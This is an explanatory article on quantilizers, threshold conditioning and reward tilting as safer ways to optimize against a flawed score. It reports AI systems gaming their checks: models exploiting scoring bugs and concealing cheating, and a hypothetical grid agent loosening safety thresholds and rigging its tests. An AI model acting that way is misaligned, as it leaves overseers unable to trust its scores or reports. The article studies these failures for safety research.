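# Threshold Conditioning, Exponential Reward Tilting and Quantilization

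## Selecting good outputs from a generator: the basic notions

Threshold conditioning, exponential reward tilting and quantilization are methods for getting better outputs from a generator. A generator is anything that produces candidates at random, such as a language model writing answers, a program choosing moves in a game, or a group of people proposing plans. Each method needs a numerical score for every output. Threshold conditioning discards the outputs that score too low. Exponential tilting keeps all the outputs but makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. A common form of reinforcement learning (training a model to get more reward) aims to produce the same distribution. A quantilizer ranks the outputs by score and picks one at random from the top few per cent.

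All of them address the same problem. Most of the generator's outputs are ordinary, and the score helps identify the better ones. But the score also contains errors, and the output with the highest score can easily be one of these errors. The essay *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* illustrates this with pictures of cats. Adjusting an image to maximize a classifier's "cat" score produces a mess of whiskers, ears and fur, whereas an image generator trained on ordinary captioned pictures produces something that looks like a cat when given the caption "cat". For an AI agent, the analogous goal is an outcome that scores well in a world that still looks normal.

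### Base distribution, score and hidden cost

A generator produces the output x with probability p(x), where x may be a sentence, a single action or a whole plan. We call p the base distribution, and every method below changes its probabilities. The score of x is R(x), which papers also call the reward, the proxy or the utility function. True value is what the people running the system want, and the score is at best an estimate of it.

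The gap between the two is the hidden cost, C(x), which is the harm an output does that the score leaves out. True value is then R(x) − C(x). Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines true performance in nearly this way, as the sum of an explicit reward and an implicit one that the designer never wrote down. Hidden cost is the implicit reward with its sign reversed. Carey also considers outputs that are better than their scores, which the convention here excludes by requiring C(x) ≥ 0. This assumption matters because the quantilizer's guarantee fails if unscored benefits can be arbitrarily large.

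*New paper*, a post in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. The agent's score is its profit. If its trading also causes a market crash, the damage is hidden cost.

The arithmetic is easier with a small invented generator that has only three possible outputs.

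| Output | Probability under p | Score R | Hidden cost C | True value R − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099999 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.000001 | 20 | 1,000,000 | −999,980 |

An exploit is an output that earns its score through a flaw in the scoring. The exploit in this example turns up once in a million draws, so someone who read a thousand outputs would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing it. It still matters because its hidden cost is 1,000,000, which makes the base distribution's expected hidden cost 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1. The average score is about 0.1, so the generator's expected harm exceeds its expected score even without any selection. The example uses a base cost of 1 so that later costs can be read as multiples of it.

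Whether a cost of 1 is acceptable depends on where the base distribution comes from. A trusted distribution is a source of behaviour, such as careful human demonstrators, whose expected harm people are prepared to accept. Carey's condition requires only that the demonstrators' expected hidden cost not exceed some number k (here k = 1), so a single action may be arbitrarily bad if such actions are rare enough. A learned base distribution, such as a language model that imitates those demonstrators, only approximates the trusted one.

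### How far a method moves the probabilities

After selection, output x has probability π(x). The density ratio π(x)/p(x) is the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of x. A method that always returned the good output would give it a density ratio of 1/0.099999, or about 10, while a method that always returned the exploit would give the exploit a ratio of 1,000,000.

The density ratio bears directly on harm, because the expected hidden cost after selection is the sum, over all outputs, of

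p(x) × [π(x)/p(x)] × C(x).

If the exploit becomes a thousand times more likely, the expected hidden cost rises from 1 to 1,000, however the probabilities of the other two outputs change.

A more common measure in machine learning is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the average of the logarithm of the density ratio under the selected distribution:

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(x) ln[π(x)/p(x)].

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Always returning the good output gives a KL divergence of ln 10, about 2.3 nats, and always returning the exploit gives about 13.8. Because KL divergence is an average, it can be tiny even when one density ratio is enormous. If the exploit's probability is raised to 0.001 and the other two outputs' probabilities are reduced in proportion, the KL divergence is only 0.006 nats, but the expected hidden cost is 1,000.

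### Why maximizing an imperfect score goes wrong

A maximizer returns whatever scores highest. In the example, it always returns the exploit, which has a score of 20 and a hidden harm of 1,000,000. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that plain reinforcement learning has the same optimum. If expected score is the only aim, the best policy (the model's rule for producing outputs) puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and treat it as a fault separate from any error in the score, because nobody would want a language model that could produce only one text, even if the score were perfect.

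Errors in the score do not always lead to disaster. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a counterexample: adding the same constant to every score makes all the numbers wrong but leaves the ranking right. An error is dangerous when it makes a bad output outscore the truly best one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives this as the condition for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the designer wanted. The exploit easily meets this condition, scoring 20 against 1. The same paper describes a milder problem in training by gradual adjustment, where the policy can stall near a bad output with a middling score, say 0.5 in the example, on the way to something better.

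Designers have run into this for years. Carey recalls a learning program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling endlessly to hit one boost instead of finishing the race, and simulated walkers that achieved high speed by growing long legs and falling over. Wahi reports a case from a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate from an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

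Capable language models also exploit flaws in their scoring. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for such behaviour attempted to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report it. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so neither finding is a guide to current rates. In the terms used here, the exploit has a smaller base probability in these models, which lowers the expected hidden cost in proportion, but strong enough selection can still bring the exploit back.

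Best-of-n shows how that happens. It draws n outputs from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score, so it selects the exploit whenever the exploit is among the n. The chance of selecting the exploit is about one in 100,000 with n = 10. With n = 1,000,000 it is about 63%, and the expected hidden cost is about 632,000. The generator and scorer are the same in both cases. Wahi cites a bound by Beirami and colleagues on how far best-of-n can move from the base distribution: ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 1.4 nats for ten draws and 12.8 for a million.

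So the amount of selection matters as much as the quality of the score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) builds on a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that, as a policy moves away from its base, true reward at first rises like the square root of the KL divergence, then levels off or falls because the policy is optimizing a proxy. Aouad and colleagues conclude that when the proxy is learned from a limited number of human-style comparisons, the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of that number, so ten times the data supports roughly 2.3 more nats. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for true preferences, and much smaller models learned proxies from up to 300,000 of its comparisons. Their theory treats true rewards as independent draws from a bell curve, so it doesn't cover an output like the exploit,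 which is far more harmful than any other.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study that kind of harm in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would be very unlikely to do any of this. They prove more generally that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable maximizer ends in catastrophe unless its score contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want, while random behaviour is safe.

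Their conditions are strong. True rewards must be independent across outcomes, or across clusters of similar outcomes, so an agent that learns one kind of outcome is terrible learns nothing about the other kinds. More hopefully, they also prove that when a KL penalty holds the agent near a harmless baseline, even a score that carries very little information can produce better results than the baseline. The theorem shows only that a suitable score and penalty strength exist, and a designer would still have to find them.

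### The selection rules

Threshold conditioning draws from the base distribution given that the outcome scores at least t:

π(x) = p(x) / P(R ≥ t) if R(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise,

where P(R ≥ t) is the base probability of reaching the threshold.

Exponential tilting multiplies each base probability by exp(R(x)/β) and then rescales, with smaller values of the temperature β giving stronger selection:

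π(x) = p(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

KL-regularized reinforcement learning trains a policy to make its expected score, minus β times its KL divergence from the base distribution, as large as possible:

maximize E_π[R(x)] − β KL(π‖p) over π.

A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by expected score:

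π(x) = p(x)/q inside the top fraction, and 0 below it,

with any output that straddles the cut-off taking the probability left over.

These rules are closely related. The tilted distribution is the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. Threshold conditioning and quantilization both discard low-scoring outputs and keep the rest in their original proportions, but the designer fixes the score threshold in the first and the fraction of outputs to keep in the second.

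These methods don't all look equally safe. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* likens conditioning on a fixed reward to satisficing, or settling for good enough, and treats conditioning on a high percentile of past rewards as a way to build a quantilizer. It describes weighting by exp(reward) as much more aggressive, since an action with a very high reward can become likely even if it was rare in the training data. This is an intuition about typical behaviour, but there is a theorem for the quantilizer. According to MIRI, Taylor shows that the expected cost of drawing from the top 10% is at most 10 times that of drawing from the base distribution.

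*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of quantilizers with a heap of apples. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, whereas someone who optimizes as hard as possible may end up choosing among only bad ones. This protection depends on the heap staying large. In the example above, a quantilizer with q set to one millionth would have only the exploit to choose from.

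*Embedded Agency* asks where "trusted" distributions come from. Suppose careful people would produce the exploit once in a million tries, and a model trained to imitate them produces it once in 100,000. It would be almost impossible to tell the two apart by reading their outputs, yet even before any selection, the model's expected hidden cost is 10, compared with 1 for the people. Which of these rules limit hidden harm, and does that limit still hold when the base distribution is a learned model?

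## Quantilizers and the guarantee they carry

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, introduced the quantilizer in 2015, in online posts and in the paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. The idea grew out of satisficing, in which an agent only has to do well enough. Such an agent has less reason to look for strange, top-ranked plans, but nothing stops it from choosing one. It could even meet its target by building a maximizer to do the work, an objection MIRI raised when it announced the paper. Taylor's quantilizer instead limits how much more likely any plan can be than it is under a base distribution, such as the actions of ordinary people.

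### The definition

Take a base distribution p and a fraction q, above 0 and at most 1. Rank the outputs by expected score, which is the average score over everything an output might lead to. For an output x, let A be the base probability of all the outputs that rank strictly above x, and let B be the base probability of all those that rank at least as high, including x itself. The quantilizer returns x with probability

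π(x) = p(x)/q if B ≤ q,

π(x) = 0 if A ≥ q,

π(x) = [p(x)/(B − A)] × [(q − A)/q] otherwise.

The last line covers outputs that straddle the cut-off. B − A is the base probability of x and everything tied with it, and q − A is the part of q that better outputs leave unfilled. With q = 0.5 in the running example, the exploit and the good output together make up 0.1 of the base distribution, so both fall within the top half and become twice as likely. Ordinary outputs get the remaining 0.8, down from 0.9.

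Tied outputs share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which includes quantilizers in a general study of decision rules, uses the same convention. Carey allows ties to be broken in any order. The cost bound holds either way, but the choice can substantially affect the actual harm, as the example of a capped score below shows.

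At q = 1 the quantilizer is the base distribution, so it only imitates. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximizer restricted to outputs the base distribution sometimes produces.

### The cost bound

Quantilization makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The density ratio is 1/q for outputs above the cut-off and 0 for those below it. At the cut-off, the ratio is 1/q multiplied by (q − A)/(B − A), and that fraction is at most 1 because q is no larger than B.

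The bound on hidden cost takes one more line:

E_π[C] = Σ π(x) C(x) ≤ Σ [p(x)/q] C(x) = E_p[C]/q.

The inequality replaces each π(x) with p(x)/q, which is at least as large. This is valid only if C(x) is never negative, since otherwise a larger probability could make the sum smaller. The inequality requires nothing else of C, so the designer doesn't need to know which outputs are harmful or to have imagined the harm.

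The bound also applies to the probability of any event. If C equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the theorem limits the event's probability to 1/q times its base probability. This is how Taylor deals with the delegation problem. If the demonstrators would launch a maximizer once in a million tries, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000, however well the maximizer would score.

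A program can approximate a quantilizer by sampling, without writing out the whole distribution. Suppose it draws 1,000 outputs from the base distribution p, ranks them and picks one at random from the best 100. It picks any given draw with probability at most 1/100, and on average 1,000 × p(x) of the draws are x. So it outputs x with probability at most 10p(x), the same bound as for the exact 0.1-quantilizer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on building quantilizers from language models, points out that the number of draws grows as 1/q, so q = 0.001 takes around a thousand draws per answer. GreaterWrong's index page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

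### The running example at different strengths

At q = 0.1, the top fraction consists of exactly the good output and the exploit, because their base probabilities add up to 0.1. Both become ten times as likely. The mean score rises from about 0.1 to about 1.0, the exploit's probability rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, and the expected hidden cost rises from 1 to 10. This cost equals the theorem's upper bound because all the harm comes from outputs in the top fraction.

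The last column of the table shows the effect of reducing the exploit's hidden cost from 1,000,000 to 1,000, which lowers the base distribution's expected cost from 1 to 0.001.

| q | Mean score | Exploit's probability | Expected hidden cost | True value | True value if the exploit costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | −9.0 | 0.99 |
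| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | −99.0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 1.02 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | −999.0 | 0.02 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 1 | 1,000,000 | −999,980 | −980 |

With the original exploit, the result gets worse the further the agent moves from imitation. The quantilizer's guarantee holds, but the result is still about ten times worse than the base distribution. Taylor's second account of quantilizers gives a sensible rule: if the agent can also do nothing, at a value of zero, it should act only when its guaranteed value is positive. By this rule, the agent should do nothing here. With the milder exploit, q = 0.1 gives nearly ten times the true value of imitation, and lowering q further starts to reduce that gain.

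KL divergence would have been a poor guide to this harm. The 0.1-quantilizer is 2.3 nats from the base distribution, while the earlier shift, which had an expected hidden cost of 1,000, was only 0.006 nats from it.

### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor proved that no rule can score higher than a quantilizer while staying within the 1/q limit. The limit must hold for every non-negative cost function, because the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful, and the proof starts from this requirement.

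Suppose all the harm falls on a single output a that the base distribution can produce, so that C(a) = 1/p(a) and C is zero everywhere else. The base distribution's expected cost is then p(a) × 1/p(a) = 1. After selection the expected cost is π(a)/p(a), which is the density ratio of a, so the limit requires that ratio to be at most 1/q. Since a could have been any output the base distribution can produce, the cap applies to all of them. If the base distribution never produces a, a cost on a adds nothing to the base average, however large it is, so the rule must never produce a either. A uniform limit on unknown harm is equivalent to a cap on the density ratio.

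The quantilizer has the highest mean score of any rule that keeps the probability of each output x at or below p(x)/q. Suppose a rule gives some probability to a low-scoring output while a higher-scoring one is still below its cap. Moving a little probability from the first to the second raises the mean score without exceeding any cap. The designer can repeat this until the highest-scoring outputs are at their caps and no probability is left to move, which produces the quantilizer.

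Carey restates the result in a form that applies to any selection rule. Let M be the rule's largest density ratio. Some hidden cost that is consistent with the demonstrations will hold the rule's true value down to the level that a quantilizer with q = 1/M guarantees, or below it. A rule that can return outputs with a base probability of zero has no guaranteed level at all. Carey applies this to methods that mix imitation with maximization. When the possible outputs form a continuum, each single output has probability zero, so an agent that always returns one best output can do unlimited harm, even if its objective includes credit for resembling the demonstrators. (A tilted distribution escapes this particular objection because it stays spread out.)

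The optimality proof also explains why a quantilizer doesn't discard the very best outputs as well. Sampling only between the 90th and 99th percentiles puts all the probability on 9% of the base distribution instead of 10%, so the largest density ratio rises from 10 to about 11. This weakens the guarantee and usually lowers the mean score. In the running example, though, it would be an excellent idea, because it removes the exploit and keeps the mean score at 1. The theorem is about harm that could be anywhere, so a designer who has good reason to think the harm is concentrated at the extreme top can do better than a quantilizer. A designer who only suspects this would be taking a risk that the theorem was meant to avoid.

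### How much base harm can be multiplied

The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's expected cost, so it is reassuring only if that cost is low. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* treats this as the central difficulty, because people need a distribution they could sample from many times without drawing anything terrible, and nobody knows how to write one down. The natural substitute is a model that imitates people, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) stresses that such a model only approximates the people it imitates.

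Even for human demonstrators, the average hidden cost is hard to measure, since a rare exploit seldom turns up in a sample. The proof of the guarantee requires only that this base average be finite, so a single action can be arbitrarily harmful. One comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* is therefore mathematically wrong to claim that the guarantee disappears without an upper limit on each action's hidden cost. The comment has some practical merit, though, because without such a limit no amount of sampling can show that the average is small.

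The size of the multiplier, 1/q, also matters. People accept the harm that careful workers occasionally do, and they might accept ten times as much for a large enough benefit, but a thousand times as much would be much harder to justify. The multiplier a task needs depends on how often the demonstrators already succeed at it. If one in ten plans from the base distribution would work, and the score can identify those plans, then q = 0.1 is enough to succeed nearly every time. If only one plan in a million would work, near-certain success requires q to be about one millionth, and the bound then permits a million times the base harm.

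*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes from this that a model that returns typical human plans is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base distribution. Lowering q makes both more likely. A reply to the post objects that quantilizers were meant as an alternative to maximizers, not as a way to make a generator safer, and that they are for cases where the base distribution really is safe and the task needs only light filtering. That seems a fairer way to judge them, but it rules out using them for the tasks where people most want a superhuman system.

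According to MIRI, Taylor's paper proposes softening the trade-off with targeted impact, which requires the agent to have a low impact only in some restricted domain. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* finds that the resulting algorithm looks the same as the ordinary one, and leaves it unclear where the improvement would come from.

Choosing q is hard even when the base distribution is good. *MONA* (2025), a paper on multi-step reward hacking, lists quantilization among the alternatives to its method, with the shortcoming that it is difficult to assess what counts as "good enough". The bound can't determine the best q, because that depends on the unknown base cost. In the table, changing the cost of one very rare output moved the best choice from q = 1 to q = 0.1.

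### When the score leaves out benefits too

So far, the analysis has assumed that the score never misses anything good. Carey drops this assumption in what the paper calls a robust reward problem. The agent knows the possible actions, the score, the demonstrators' distribution and the range of possible hidden rewards. It also knows the limit k on the demonstrators' average hidden cost, now net of any hidden benefit. It has to choose the distribution over actions with the highest guaranteed true value, meaning the true value under the least favourable hidden reward that fits these facts.

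Suppose that an output can be better than its score by at most b. The old proof still works after a shift. C + b is never negative, and its base average is at most k + b, so its average after selection is at most (k + b)/q. Subtracting b again gives

E_π[C] ≤ k/q + b(1 − q)/q.

With k = 1, b = 1 and q = 0.1, the limit rises from 10 to 19. The extra 9 covers the case where demonstrators do some harm and some unscored good, and selection multiplies the harm while losing the good. In this setting, a quantilizer still has the best possible guarantee for the right choice of q (which may be 1). In Carey's other two settings, no quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 has the best guarantee. In the table below, L is the greatest harm that any single output can do.

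| What the score may leave out | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of any size, benefits up to b | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's mean score − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
| Harm up to L, benefits of any size | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Highest score − L, or base mean score − k |
| Harm and benefits of any size | Imitating | Base mean score − k |

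If harm cannot exceed L, the maximizer gets the highest available score and loses at most L, so maximizing is the better choice when L is small enough. With the example's scores, k = 1 and a limit of 5 units of harm, maximizing guarantees 20 − 5 = 15, while imitating guarantees only −0.9. If the limit is 1,000,000, imitating has a far better guarantee.

When neither harm nor benefit has a limit, any departure from the demonstrators can be ruinous. Suppose that each ordinary output in the example has an unscored benefit of one billion, and each good output has an unscored harm of about nine billion. These cancel almost exactly over the base distribution, so the demonstrators' average unscored effect is close to zero. A 0.1-quantilizer drops all the ordinary outputs and keeps the good ones, for an expected loss of about nine billion. Making both figures a thousand times larger multiplies the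 loss by a thousand and leaves the demonstrators' average where it was.

A guarantee is meant to cover even contrived examples like this one, which needs the score to favour exactly the outputs with large hidden harms. It may be reasonable to assume that the score leaves out little besides harms when the job is narrow and its product is well understood. The last row of the table looks more realistic for an agent with open-ended powers, whose actions have long chains of good and bad consequences.

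### Butterfly effects

Taylor raised a version of this worry in 2015, and MIRI lists it among the known weaknesses of quantilizers, along with poor behaviour in repeated games. Small actions can have enormous consequences through butterfly effects. Perhaps most ordinary actions are either very good or very bad in the long run, and people tolerate them because the two kinds roughly cancel. If only harm is counted, the base distribution would then already be very harmful. A quantilizer might preserve most of that harm without the benefit that used to balance it.

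Suppose half of all ordinary actions turn out 1,000 units better than they score and the other half 1,000 units worse. The demonstrators' gains and losses then cancel on average. Their expected harm, ignoring the gains, is 500 units, so the bound for q = 0.1 is 5,000, which is useless because no action can do more than 1,000 units of harm. If the score is unrelated to these distant effects, the top tenth contains both kinds of action equally, and the quantilizer's gains and losses also cancel on average. But if high-scoring actions are mostly harmful, the quantilizer loses up to 1,000 units per action on average.

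So the main question is whether the score correlates with the hidden consequences, and in which direction. Independence is a natural guess for the flap of a butterfly's wing, but less natural for an agent that can predict long-run effects, because many ways of raising a score take resources or attention from something the score doesn't measure. The cost bound doesn't help decide between these possibilities.

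### When the whole top fraction is bad

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong plotted each possible action's score against its hidden cost to examine how quantilizers fail. In the favourable case, many actions have mediocre scores and low cost, fewer have high scores and low cost, and very few have extreme scores and enormous cost. With a well-chosen q, the quantilizer selects mostly from the middle group. If q is too large, it selects mostly mediocre actions and improves little. If q is too small, it selects only from the costly group. In some problems there is no middle group, because the only way to score well is to do harm. Any agent that seeks a high score then does badly, including a quantilizer, because the score itself is flawed.

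These cases are compatible with the theorem. If every output in the top fraction had a hidden cost of 100, then at q = 0.1 the base distribution's expected cost would be at least 10. A designer who had correctly established that the base distribution's expected cost was only 0.01 could rule this out, because the average cost in the top tenth could then be at most 0.1. Armstrong's cases are a problem for designers who have a score and hope the base distribution is safe, but have no reliable estimate of its expected cost.

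Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove a related result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agent moves between the states of an environment and observes a false reward in a limited number of them. It explores until it has visited every state, then picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose there are 100 states, one of which may be corrupt, and ten have an observed reward of at least 0.9 out of 1. A random choice among the ten picks an uncorrupted state with probability at least 0.9, so the expected true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that maximizes observed reward could stay in the corrupt state and earn nothing. If ten states are corrupt, however, they could be the ten with the highest observed rewards, and the bound falls to 0. This is the same problem as Armstrong's bad top fraction, except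 that the guarantee here requires counting the corrupt states instead of estimating the base cost.

Armstrong also suggested a different cut-off, where the agent chooses among the actions whose scores are within some percentage of the best available score. This avoids filling the selection with mediocre actions, but it's more likely to leave only terrible ones. In the running example, the highest score is 20, so an action must score at least 18 to be within 10% of it, and only the exploit does.

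His remedy is to cap the score and make sure that some safe action can reach the cap. For example, an agent might get the maximum score for making one paperclip, with the steel and tools within reach, so that many harmless plans score as well as any exotic one. Capping the earlier example's score at 1 makes the good output and the exploit tie at the top. If they share the probability in proportion to how common they were, the exploit's chance stays at one in 100,000 for every q of 0.1 or less, and the expected hidden cost stops rising at 10 even as q goes to zero. If the tie were instead broken arbitrarily and the exploit came first, a small enough q would bring back the full cost of 1,000,000.

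## Conditioning on an outcome above a threshold

When a programmer asks a language model for code, tests each attempt and discards the failures, they are conditioning the model on success. If the tests always give the same result for the same code, this procedure is a quantilizer, and the limit on hidden harm applies to it. However, the programmer chose only the tests, and q depends on how often the model passes them.

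### The identity with quantilization

Let q be the pass rate, P(R ≥ t). If the score is a fixed function of the output, the chance of drawing x and having it pass is p(x) for a passing output and 0 for a failing one. Dividing by q gives

π(x) = p(x)/q if R(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

Every passing output outscores every failing one, so the passing outputs are the top fraction q of the base distribution, and the formula is the quantilizer's with nothing straddling the cut-off. The density ratio is 1/q for every output that the filter can return. The KL divergence is therefore ln(1/q), and the cost bound carries over without a new proof. (If chance helps to decide the score, the filter also selects for luck, and the identity fails.)

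Benjamin Kolb's project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* calls threshold conditioning a slightly restrictive version of quantilization. A threshold accepts or rejects tied outputs together, so only some pass rates are available. In the running example, where the good output scores 1 and the exploit scores 20, a threshold of 1 gives a pass rate of 0.1. Raising the threshold to 1.01 leaves only the exploit, which lowers the pass rate to one in a million and raises the expected hidden cost from 10 to 1,000,000. A quantilizer can use a fraction in between, such as q = 0.05, where the expected hidden cost is 20.

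Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach the same distribution by another route. Taylor's optimality theorem forbids any density ratio above a cap M = 1/q. Sriraman and Block allow higher ratios but charge for them, with the penalty

Σ p(x) max(π(x)/p(x) − M, 0),

which is the total probability in excess of the cap. Scores in their setting start at zero, and they multiply the penalty by the highest possible score. Moving probability above the cap can then never gain more than it costs. They prove that the best policy is the base distribution conditioned on a score in the top 1/M. With a smaller multiplier, the optimum can take a more complicated form.

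Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, measures how much conditioning changes the policy with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, the variance of the density ratio under the base distribution. Russo proves that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, and that the policy changes only as much as it improves. For a single output that either passes or fails, conditioning raises the success rate from q to 1, a relative gain of 1/q − 1, which equals the χ² divergence. Russo calls the method conservative for this reason. But the divergence is 9 at q = 0.1 and 999,999 at q = one in a million, so the method is conservative only relative to the gain in score. It offers no extra protection against harm that the score doesn't measure.

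### Fixed thresholds and fixed fractions

On any single task, conditioning on a threshold is equivalent to using a quantilizer whose fraction equals the threshold's pass rate. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks contrasts satisficing, which uses a fixed target, with quantilizing, which uses a percentile target. This difference appears only when the task changes. The table compares a fixed threshold with a 0.1-quantilizer on an easy task, where half of the base outputs pass the threshold, and on a hard task, where one in a million does.

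| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold: density ratio | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Fixed threshold: chance that the result passes | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1-quantilizer: largest density ratio | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1-quantilizer: chance that the result passes | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |

On the hard task, the quantilizer nearly always returns a failing result, which the user can see. Conditioning on the fixed threshold returns a passing result on both tasks, and the user cannot tell from the result that the permitted multiple of the base harm has risen from 2 to 1,000,000.

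The average pass rate can also hide the problem by making selection look gentle. Suppose a company applies one threshold to 1,000 tasks, 999 easy and one hard. If it samples equally from all of them, about half of its draws pass, but the permitted multiple of the base harm, averaged over the tasks, is about 1,000. Nearly all of that average comes from the hard task.

Marks favours setting the target at a percentile of past scores, such as the 95th. This fixes the fraction of outputs that reach the target only if the past scores come from the same task or from tasks of similar difficulty. If the pool mixes easy and hard tasks, the whole top 5% may come from the easy ones, and outputs on the hard tasks will then almost never reach the target.

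### Rejection sampling

The most direct implementation draws an output, checks its score, and repeats until one passes. The chance that it returns a passing output x on the first draw is p(x). On the second draw it is (1 − q)p(x), since the first must have failed, and so on. The sum is

p(x)[1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = p(x)/q,

so the method is exact even though the program never needs to know q. It takes 1/q draws on average. At q = 0.1 that means ten draws, though about 4% of requests need more than 30.

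*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that drawing more samples is an inefficient use of computation, because the strength of selection grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws. Doubling the draws adds 0.69 nats, and a developer might do better to use the computation for a larger model. Sriraman and Block prove that cleverer sampling can't remove the need for many draws in general. In the worst case, a method that can only draw outputs and score them needs M draws, up to logarithmic factors, to match a policy whose density ratios go as high as M.

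The expense has one advantage for safety, which is that a long run of failures reveals a low pass rate. If 1,000 draws produce no success, q is probably below 0.003, and any success that finally turns up will have a density ratio of more than 300. A program can act on this by stopping after n draws and returning nothing. The probability that it returns x is then at most n × p(x), because x must be among the n draws. On the hard task with n = 10, the program comes back empty-handed in all but about one request in 100,000. If returning nothing is harmless, the user has swapped an invisible risk for a visible failure. (A user who keeps pressing "retry" swaps it back.)

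The last bound doesn't depend on the threshold. Any rule that returns one of n independent draws from the base distribution has a density ratio of at most n, however it uses the scores.

Developers often sample and filter once, then train the model on the outputs that passed. Russo notes that this is now a core part of preparing language models for release. For text, the training target is exactly the conditional distribution. A model that perfectly imitates every token choice in the passing texts also reproduces their distribution as whole texts, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The trained model needs only one draw per answer, so the user no longer sees how many attempts failed and can't tell from that count that the pass rate was low. A real model also imitates imperfectly, so it can return outputs that the filter would have rejected.

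### Models prompted with a score

Another approach is to train a model on both good and bad examples, each labeled with its score, and then give it a high score as input when it is used. The best-known case is the decision transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for tasks such as video games. Its training data are recorded runs, each represented as a repeating sequence of the return-to-go (the total reward from that moment to the end of the run), the state of the game and the action taken. The model learns to predict each action from the items before it.

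To use the model, an operator enters the desired total as the first return-to-go and subtracts each reward as the model earns it. If the target is 100 and the first move earns 7, the next entry is 93. As *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (2024) explains, these updates give the policy its remaining distance from the target. Ideally, according to *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026), one trained model represents a different policy for each target.

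Marks argues that a model given a target score learns to behave like the past episodes that got that score, which is different from maximizing the chance of getting it. Marks was replying to a commenter on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* who read the target as an instruction to reach the score by any means, and who predicted that a model which had once stumbled on a reward hack would switch to it at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the same view as Marks and describes the method as close to conditional behaviour cloning, which imitates the runs that achieved a given return. On this reading, the model approximates a conditional distribution, so density ratios still apply. The transformer seems to matter little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work by Emmons and colleagues in which a much smaller network without a transformer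 did as well on most of a standard set of simulated movement tasks.

A decision transformer conditions on R = r, an exact score, whereas a quantilizer conditions on R ≥ t. The exact version is

p(x | R = r) = p(x)/P(R = r) if R(x) = r, and 0 otherwise.

Conditioning on an exact score r gives a density ratio of 1/P(R = r), which is at least as large as 1/P(R ≥ r) and often much larger. Suppose that scores are whole numbers from 1 to 100, all equally likely. Conditioning on a score of 91 or more gives a mean score of 95.5 and a density ratio of 10. Conditioning on exactly 95 gives nearly the same mean score but a density ratio of 100, so the guarantee is ten times weaker with no gain in score. If scores vary continuously, any exact score has probability zero and the guarantee disappears. In practice, a trained network will blur neighbouring scores together over a range that nobody has chosen.

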